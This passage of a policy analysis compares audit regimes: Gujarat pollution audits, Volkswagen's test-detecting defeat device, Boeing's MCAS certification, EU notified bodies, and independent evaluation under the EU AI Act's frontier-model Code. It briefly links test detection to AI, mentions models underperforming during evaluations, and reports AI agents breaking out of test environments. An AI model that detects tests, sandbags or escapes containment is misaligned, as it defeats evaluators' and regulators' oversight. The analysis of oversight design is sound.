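They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from less pollution. They called these estimates "far from definitive", partly because they counted only equipment in the cost of cleaning up.

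### Which changes mattered

The experiment tested the changes as a package because the researchers had too few factories to try them separately, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The researchers also argued that some of the changes would do little alone. Repeat checks would be a weak deterrent if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Without repeat checks, an auditor could simply keep a higher fee or return part of it to the factory. New York's inspection stations show the limits of fixing prices while letting customers choose the station, since the stations compete by passing cars instead.

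The evidence on two of the changes is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, though something else might have changed at the same time. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if a college had recently repeated one of their readings at another factory. This suggests that the risk of a repeat check has some effect even when the factory hires the auditor.

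The test also lasted only two years, and auditors and the college staff who checked them might have begun to collude if they had dealt with each other for longer. Factories under both systems knew the dates of audit visits in advance, so they could run their filters properly on those days.

A deployment gate would put more pressure on the auditor, because a bad result can stop a launch, whereas a factory in Gujarat could keep operating unless the board acted. Assigning a new auditor every year can be wasteful where the auditor needs a long time to understand the client, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in such cases.

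The repeat check is the hardest part to copy for AI. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later, measure the same pollutant with the same method, and compare the result with a legal limit. Evaluators of AI models have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, so if two evaluators disagree, it may not be clear that either was careless or dishonest. Random assignment and central payment don't depend on such a measure, but without one it is difficult to reward accuracy or to tell whether these changes have improved it.

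### After the experiment

The board approved a permanent version in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped fund the study. It included random assignment, a fee set in advance and repeat checks by academic auditors. 3ie did not list the bonus for accuracy among the changes. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the board's officials can choose who audits a factory. Factories pay a fixed fee, which replaces the research money that funded the experiment. J-PAL's case study, last updated in September 2022, describes this system as still running but gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since the change.

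India's central government adopted random assignment in its Environment Audit Rules, issued on 29 August 2025. The rules create a national profession of registered auditors to supplement inspections by existing regulators. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the rules' effect will depend on factors beyond the text, including whether auditors are independent in practice and regulators enforce the results. A legal critique, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

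## Products that differed from what regulators saw, at Volkswagen and Boeing

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected an official test. Gujarat's factories could have done something similar manually, because they knew their audit dates in advance. Boeing described one version of a flight-control function to its regulator, then made the function about four times as powerful without updating key certification documents.

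Volkswagen and Boeing both completed the tests their regulators required. Volkswagen designed its cars around the test, so a less predictable test could have exposed the company. Boeing changed its aircraft without reopening the assessment, so the regulator's reviewers had to learn of the change before they could evaluate it.

### How the cars recognised a test

Before selling a car model, a manufacturer needs type approval (called certification in the United States), which is official permission based on tests of sample vehicles. The emissions test takes place in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule allows regulators to compare cars, but it also lets a manufacturer program a car to recognise the test.

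The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog. Diesel cars need equipment to remove them. One type periodically burns extra fuel to clean itself, and another uses a urea solution that someone has to refill.

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected a test by monitoring the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers can run for miles while its steering wheel barely moves. When the inputs matched the test, the car switched to a second set of engine settings, which Volkswagen intended only for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

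In normal driving, the software made the pollution controls less effective, and NOx emissions reached up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Such software is a "defeat device", which US law bans. The method works against any test a product can detect, a concern that also applies to some AI models.

### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, exposed the cheating by accident. It hired a team at West Virginia University to test diesel cars sold in the United States. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers who did the tests, recounts that the ICCT wanted the results to show European legislators that low NOx emissions were feasible. The project's award was about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

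For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California, covering highways, cities and mountain roads. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Two of the three also went through the standard laboratory test at the California regulator's facility. The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

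| | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Car A (Volkswagen) | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Car B (Volkswagen) | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Car C (another make) | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

The team had checked the cars for fault codes and found none, so a broken part was an unlikely explanation. Cold engines could not explain the gap either. Engines usually emit more NOx when cold, and only the laboratory test included a cold start, so on that basis the road figures should have been lower.

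High emissions on the road did not prove fraud, because steep hills and hard acceleration can push an honestly designed car over the limit, as Car C's result on the mountain route suggests. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars and did not name the makers in their report. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens.

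European officials already knew that laboratory results could mislead. ICCT (2014) assembled road data on 15 diesel cars, covering 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres. Nearly all the organisations that supplied its European data belonged to a European Commission working group that was preparing to add road tests to type approval.

The road data in the West Virginia report raised suspicion, but regulators did not publicly accuse Volkswagen until 16 months later. A voluntary recall in December 2014 did not fix the problem. The EPA and California's regulator then told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions. The company's engineers admitted to the defeat device only after this threat, on 3 September 2015, and the agencies announced the violations on 18 September.

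About 482,000 cars in the United States were affected, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*. They had four-cylinder engines and came from model years 2009 to 2015. The EPA later found defeat devices in larger engines too, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software.

### Penalties and road tests

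In 2016, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, or roughly $30,000 per car, to settle claims over the smaller American diesels, mostly by buying them back or modifying them and compensating their owners. In 2017, it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

Penalties on this scale should deter almost any carmaker that expects to be caught. But Volkswagen sold the cars for seven model years and may have thought detection very unlikely. Regulators needed a different kind of test to make detection more likely, because the software could get the cars through the same laboratory test any number of times.

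The European Union began requiring road tests for new car models in September 2017. The manufacturer or test service drives the car on public roads with portable instruments, much as the West Virginia team did. The first version allowed a car to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit, and the EU later reduced this to about 1.5 times. A road test is harder for a car's software to detect because traffic and routes vary, but its rules set ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style. A manufacturer could still program a car to pollute more outside those ranges.

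A 2018 EU regulation, which has applied to new approvals since September 2020, added checks on vehicles already on the market. National authorities must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered in their country the year before. The European Commission can also test vehicles itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Previously, enforcement depended heavily on the national authority that had approved the model, and that authority might be reluctant to embarrass itself or a large local employer.

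On-road emissions from new diesel cars seem to have fallen. Roadside sensors in European cities, which sample the exhaust of passing cars, have recorded much lower NOx from models that had to pass the road test than from earlier ones. The road test's share of the fall is harder to determine, because Volkswagen's penalties and cities' plans to restrict diesels gave manufacturers other reasons to cut emissions in the same years.

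### Boeing employees who represent the regulator

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before an airline can fly it, but the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. Under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, a unit inside Boeing represents the agency. Other Boeing engineers supply tests and analyses, and the unit's members decide whether these meet FAA rules. The FAA supervises the unit, but Boeing employs its members.

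The fullest account of the 737 MAX's certification is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. Most of the checking was therefore much closer to self-assessment than to independent evaluation.

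### How MCAS gained power

Boeing developed the MAX in response to a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Boeing wanted to use larger engines, but the 1960s airframe sat too low to fit them under the wings, so it mounted them further forward and higher up. This made the aircraft tend to pitch up in certain steep manoeuvres, which could lead to a stall.

Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had been more cautious with an earlier version on a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let a pilot switch it off by pulling back on the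 controls.

As first designed for the MAX, MCAS operated only at high speeds, in conditions that passenger flights rarely encounter, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved a version that worked at lower speeds and could repeatedly move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. The chief project engineer later told the committee's staff that when he approved the design, he had not known that it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

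### What the FAA's reviewers were not told

A review by aviation authorities from several countries, cited by the House Committee, found that Boeing did not update the certification plans or some of the safety documents to describe the expanded MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had changed. But the agency's certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they had been unaware of the revision, according to Courthouse News. The flight tests were also an incomplete check, because some in late 2016 used the older, weaker version, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

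Within hours of the redesign's approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

Boeing also withheld a flight simulator result from the FAA, though no rule specifically required the company to share it. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in the simulator when MCAS activated without cause, and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing's internal documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020) reports that the company gave MCAS a less critical safety rating, which let it avoid more complex assessments.

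The minutes of a 2013 meeting are the strongest evidence that Boeing wanted less scrutiny. Employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to the plan.

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its staff had repeatedly described the system to regulators by name, had called it new, and had disclosed its wider operating range. Parts of the record support this. For example, FAA staff saw the expanded version in flight tests. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, also concluded in 2021 that Boeing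 and the FAA had followed the established process.

If so, the process was badly flawed. It relied on the manufacturer to say which changes from an earlier model were significant. Boeing did not name MCAS, so the FAA did not focus on it, according to the inspector general's report as quoted in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. New York's hiring rule had a similar coverage problem, but here it arose within the certification process. Boeing could not avoid certification, but it could influence how closely anyone examined a particular part.

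### The crashes

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS soon after take-off from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots fought it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had experienced the same fault on that aircraft the day before. They survived because a third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. Their captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out that step, so the next crew didn't know about it.

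On 10 March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after every other civil aviation authority had done so.

Boeing told AIN (2020) that it had changed MCAS so that a single sensor could not activate the system and the system could not activate repeatedly. The MAX returned to service in November 2020.

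### The case for delegation

The FAA could not do all of this work itself without far more staff. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a blog post that defends delegation, the agency has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. The people who designed an aircraft also usually understand it best. The FAA relied on delegation during many years of what its own inspector general calls an excellent safety record, so two crashes do not show that delegation generally fails.

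The history of MCAS supports the argument about expertise. In December 2015, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, an adviser to the unit asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. The two people who raised these questions had identified the fault that later contributed to both crashes.

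But their expertise did not help the FAA, because nobody told the agency about the concerns, and no specific rule required anyone to. The inspector general found that Boeing's unit was not set up to make its members adequately independent. In November 2018 the FAA opened a compliance action against Boeing over undue pressure on unit members, in a matter unrelated to the Lion Air crash.

Having the government make all the decisions would not necessarily solve this. The FAA initially kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and approval of the other in January 2017, just after rejecting a draft that needed corrections. It approved the aircraft in March 2017.

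FAA managers have also overruled their own specialists. Boeing removed copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and managers reversed the decision a week later. No customer received one of these aircraft before the approval, but an FAA official told the committee's staff that he thought Boeing had gamed the system by building first and pleading a tight delivery schedule.

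During the checks on the repaired MAX, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced these tests.

Delegation is much easier to defend for routine checks against a settled standard, where a supervisor can repeat a sample of the work, than for deciding whether a feature is new enough to need a closer look. That decision can add months of delay and new training costs for airlines, so the manufacturer's staff face the most pressure when making it.

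### The 2020 law and Boeing's powers in 2026

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. They must also disclose later design changes that would materially alter their earlier submissions. Boeing's certification documents did not include such an update. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturers' employees who represent it, and the law forbids their supervisors from interfering with their work.

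As of June 2026, the FAA had not finished updating its "changed product rule", which governs how updated versions of older aircraft meet newer safety standards. The inspector general had recommended the update so that the rule would deal better with new technology, and the FAA had agreed to it in 2021.

Boeing has regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA had taken this power away for the 737 MAX after the crashes and for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects. FAA officials tried to return it in August 2023, but the inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787, according to View from the Wing. The FAA halted the plan after a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024.

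In the second attempt, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks from September 2025. The agency found comparable production quality over eight months, according to an FAA press release (2026), and let Boeing issue all certificates for both models from 20 July 2026. This comparison is better evidence than three inspections, though Boeing knew that the FAA was watching and which weeks were its own. The FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits.

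However, an airworthiness certificate would not have prevented either crash, because it confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design, and the dangerous version of MCAS was part of that design. New designs need separate approval, and Boeing still cannot approve the next two versions of the MAX on its own.

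## European certification, from breast implants to the AI Act

The FAA lets Boeing employees check much of Boeing's work. The European Union instead requires an outside certifier for many products that can injure people, although the manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier. Manufacturers of lifts, gas boilers and medical devices have worked under this system for decades, and the EU's AI Act extends it to a few kinds of AI system. For most other uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk, developers will assess their own systems. Developers of frontier models can follow a voluntary code that asks for independent evaluation, with two exceptions.

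### How notified bodies work

EU law sets general safety requirements for a type of product, and technical standards fill in the detail. A manufacturer declares that its product meets the requirements and puts a CE mark on it, which allows it to be sold throughout the EU. The manufacturer's own assessment is enough for a walking stick, but a heart valve first needs a certificate from a notified body. National governments authorise these organisations and notify the European Commission of each one.

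A notified body is both evaluator and gatekeeper, since a manufacturer can't sell a heart valve without a certificate from one. But under the law that governed medical devices from the 1990s until 2021, one body's refusal did not bind the others. A manufacturer could apply to any body in any member state that was authorised for its type of product, and the certificate was valid in all member states. Around 80 bodies competed for medical device work. They differed in price and speed, and probably in strictness, because different governments supervised them.

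In 2012 British journalists posed as the makers of a new hip implant. Their paperwork described a design much like one already recalled for shedding metal into patients' bodies. The journalists reported that a notified body in Slovakia was prepared to certify it.

### The PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, sold silicone breast implants under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing firm. In 2010 it emerged that PIP had been using low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone, as the law firm Bristows recounts. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received its implants.

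According to the National Law Review, TÜV Rheinland had to audit PIP's quality management system (its procedures for buying materials and for making and checking products), examine the design of the implants and monitor the implants after they went on sale. PIP's paperwork described an implant filled with approved gel, so an auditor who read only the paperwork would have found nothing wrong with the filling.

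TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. In those years it never had an implant tested and never looked at the company's business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff hid the evidence before the auditors came.

Auditors could have found the fraud at little cost by checking the purchase records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an implant takes 300 grams of gel and a factory sells 100,000 implants a year, so it needs 30 tonnes of approved gel. If its invoices show that it bought only five tonnes, an auditor can tell without cutting any implants open that most of them contain something else.

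### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt had PIP implants fitted in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. By then PIP was insolvent, so she sued its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000, arguing that an inspection of delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what a notified body's duties were.

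In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at a manufacturer's business records. If it had evidence that a device might break the rules, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but that national law determined whether those people could claim damages from a careless notified body. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, describe the court as returning the question to national courts.

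Under the ruling, a notified body had to investigate once it had evidence of a problem, but it had no general duty to make the checks that would produce much of that evidence. Surgeons' reports of ruptured implants could start an investigation, but only after patients had been harmed.

National courts had already disagreed, and they continued to do so. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts rejected the similar claims they heard. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, though in 2020 it accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body. A French appeal court overturned the Toulon judgment in 2015, France's highest civil court revived the case in 2018, and a Paris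 appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021. Mas had received a four-year prison sentence for fraud in 2013.

The Paris finding against the evaluator came 11 years after the fraud was discovered, and a German patient with the same implants might have got nothing. A penalty this late and uncertain gives a notified body little reason to risk annoying its client with a surprise visit.

### Stricter certifiers, and too few of them

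The medical device regulation that the EU adopted in 2017 requires notified bodies to audit each manufacturer of riskier devices without notice at least once every five years, in addition to yearly announced audits, and to test samples of what the factory produces. The Commission had already recommended in 2013 that notified bodies compare how much raw material a manufacturer buys with how many products it makes.

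Other provisions are meant to stop manufacturers from shopping for a lenient notified body. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused. The regulation also bars anyone from leading the audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. The manufacturer still picks and pays the notified body, so the regulation did not adopt the central features of the Gujarat experiment.

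Governments also became stricter with the notified bodies. Each body had to apply for authorisation again, and experts from the Commission and other member states joined the national officials in assessing the applications. Some bodies stopped certifying medical devices, and others waited years for approval. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 bodies had authorisation, down from more than 50 shortly before.

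Those 20 or so bodies had to reassess nearly every device that already held a certificate, under more demanding rules. The Commission's figures show how far behind they fell:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Old certificates due to expire between 2022 and May 2024 | about 22,800 |
| Applications for new certificates by October 2022 | 8,120 |
| New certificates issued by October 2022 | 1,990 |
| New certificates expected by May 2024 at that pace | about 7,000 |

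These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because manufacturers were dropping some old products and a new certificate can cover several old ones. But 17,000 of the old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024, and hospitals faced losing devices that nobody thought unsafe. In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, if the manufacturer applied for a new certificate in time and did not significantly change the device. Some devices can therefore stay on sale under PIP-era rules until 11 years after the EU replaced those rules.

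The postponement was probably right, since the alternative was to block safe products to catch a few bad ones. But the shortage was foreseeable, because the EU made the check harder while cutting the number of organisations allowed to do it, then set a deadline for all of the work.

### High-risk AI systems

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics and law enforcement. It also covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market. Who carries out the assessment depends on the type of system.

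| Type of system | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit, education and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied recognised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometrics | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and similar products | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

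Where police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

Hiring software is in the first row. Unlike in New York, the provider will assess its own product, but authorities will be able to order the product off the market if it breaks the rules. The EU also closes much of New York's loophole. A provider can decide that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task, but the provider must write down its reasons. It can't use this exemption if the system profiles people, as software that scores job applicants normally does, regardless of how much weight an employer says it gives the score.

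Self-assessment is weaker than certification, but certifying the many thousands of potential products covered by the list might not have been possible. The EU had just seen about 20 notified bodies struggle to recertify the medical device industry. Biometrics was the exception, partly because misidentifying someone can lead to an arrest.

The dates in the table were originally August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports two reasons from the law's recitals, which are that harmonised standards were late and that countries were slow to set up their national authorities. Without standards, a provider that assesses itself has only general legal language to measure its product against, and every biometric system needs a notified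 body. Without a national authority, nobody can authorise notified bodies in that country. The EU postponed the AI duties before most of the evaluators could have started, whereas its medical device rules were already in place when it ran out of evaluators.

The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension, but the medical device deadlines were also fixed and were later extended. The delay gives providers a reason to launch early, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterward. A provider that expects to struggle with the assessment can avoid it by launching in November 2027 and making no significant design changes after the duties start.

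### The Code of Practice for frontier models

Notified bodies have no role in approving frontier models. The AI Act treats the most capable of these as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The developer can ask the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, for a waiver (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

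Coverage is easier to check than in New York because it depends on a model's training compute rather than on how a customer uses the model. But the threshold goes out of date as computing gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years.

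The Act requires developers to evaluate these models but does not require the evaluators to be independent. That requirement comes from a voluntary document, the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). A developer can sign the Code and follow it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed this chapter. Meta has not signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company that doesn't sign must show in another adequate way that it meets the Act's requirements and, according to the Commission's guidelines, may receive more requests for information.

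The Code's main rule, in Appendix 3.5, is that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies. The Code names four such risks that every signatory must consider: loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The evaluation is part of a full risk assessment that the developer must finish before putting the model on the market.

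"Independent" means that the evaluator does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The definition is demanding, but the developer still chooses the evaluator. "Adequately qualified" means that the evaluator knows the risk in question, has experience testing models, has proper information security and has agreed to keep commercial secrets.

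The developer must also give evaluators what they need, including, as appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning, and earlier test results. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. It asks for methods that reduce the risk of a model performing below its ability during a test, which would be the AI counterpart of Volkswagen's test mode. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, so it can't easily train the model to pass.

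All of this is firmer than what developers promise in their own safety frameworks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's framework as providing for external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible".

### The first exception: similarly safe models

A developer can skip the external evaluation for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must meet three conditions:

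1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause that kind of harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability if it does not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards or a new design, that could materially increase the risk.

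The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model in detail and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

This exception lets scarce evaluators spend their time on the model most likely to be dangerous. Developers often release a model in several sizes. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in large, medium and small versions called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it need not repeat all the work for Sonnet. A developer will find it hard to use the exception for a new flagship, because a flagship is usually meant to outperform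 the last one.

But the developer decides for itself whether the exception applies, and the wording is looser than it looks in two ways. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider ever evaluated it. And a model that used the exception can apparently become the reference for the next one, once it has completed the rest of the assessment and the AI Office has its report. Suppose a developer releases six models in a row, each scoring two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. It might call every step minor, although the sixth model is 12 points above the original. The developer has to justify each use of the exception in its report to the AI Office, so an attentive official could stop this, but the total increase could be missed because each report compares the new model with the one just before.

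If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months either to find another reference or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Under the Code, the newer model does not automatically come off the market during those months.

### The second exception: no evaluator

The other exception applies when a developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the ones it identified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, but it does not need the AI Office's permission to go ahead.

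The Code does not specify what a developer must offer to pay evaluators. It requires that they get adequate access and time, but a company could advertise terms that few qualified organisations would accept, receive no suitable replies and release the model. The company would have to explain in its report how it met the conditions, but the AI Office would find it difficult to judge that explanation unless it could see the terms and ask the evaluators why they declined.

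Under the medical device rules, by contrast, a manufacturer that couldn't find a notified body couldn't sell its device, so the shortage grew into a crisis and the EU had to postpone the deadline for everyone. Under the Code, a developer that can't find an evaluator can still release its product but is asked to be more careful. This avoids a backlog but removes much of the pressure to train more evaluators, since a lack of them doesn't block any launch. A public evaluator of last resort would be a middle course. According to The Decoder, the first draft of the Code named the AI Office as one of the possible testers before deployment. In the final version, the office may support small and medium-sized firms, but developers are still responsible for finding an evaluator.

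### When the report reaches the AI Office

A signatory describes its tests, safeguards and reasons for releasing the model in a Model Report, and must give the AI Office access to it by the time the model goes on the market. There is no waiting period, so a developer can send the report on launch day and release the model before the office has read it.

A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may also send an interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the developer judged the risks acceptable, including whether and how external evaluators influenced the decision, but it need not contain the test results or the evaluators' own reports. The office could therefore have to wait three weeks after a release to read what the independent evaluators found.

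A developer has to settle its safety framework at least two weeks before launch and share it with the office within five business days. The office should therefore have the general rules about a week before the model is out, but it won't know how the model scored.

Under the Code, the developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk, decides whether the model meets them, and promises not to release the model if it doesn't. An evaluator can't block a release, even if its results are alarming. The developer must include the evaluator's report if one is available and confidentiality allows, and the evaluator keeps control over publishing its findings.

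The Code is better designed for what happens after release. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially alters its abilities or behaviour must complete a new assessment before customers get the changed version. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them. After launch, it must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again with an exception for similarly safe models. It may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow its disclosure rules, and it can ordinarily delay publication by at most 30 business days.

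### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and can evaluate one before release. However, a developer does not have to wait for this evaluation before releasing a model.

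For a large company, the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of sales (0.03 × 365). A developer that expects to lose more than that by holding back a model for testing would gain by skipping the test, even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine. The Commission's power to take a model off the EU market is a much bigger threat. On 11 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing the news agency AFP).

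The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations, so the office is at least checking the requirement to which the two exceptions apply. The Commission has not named the recipients of that set. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

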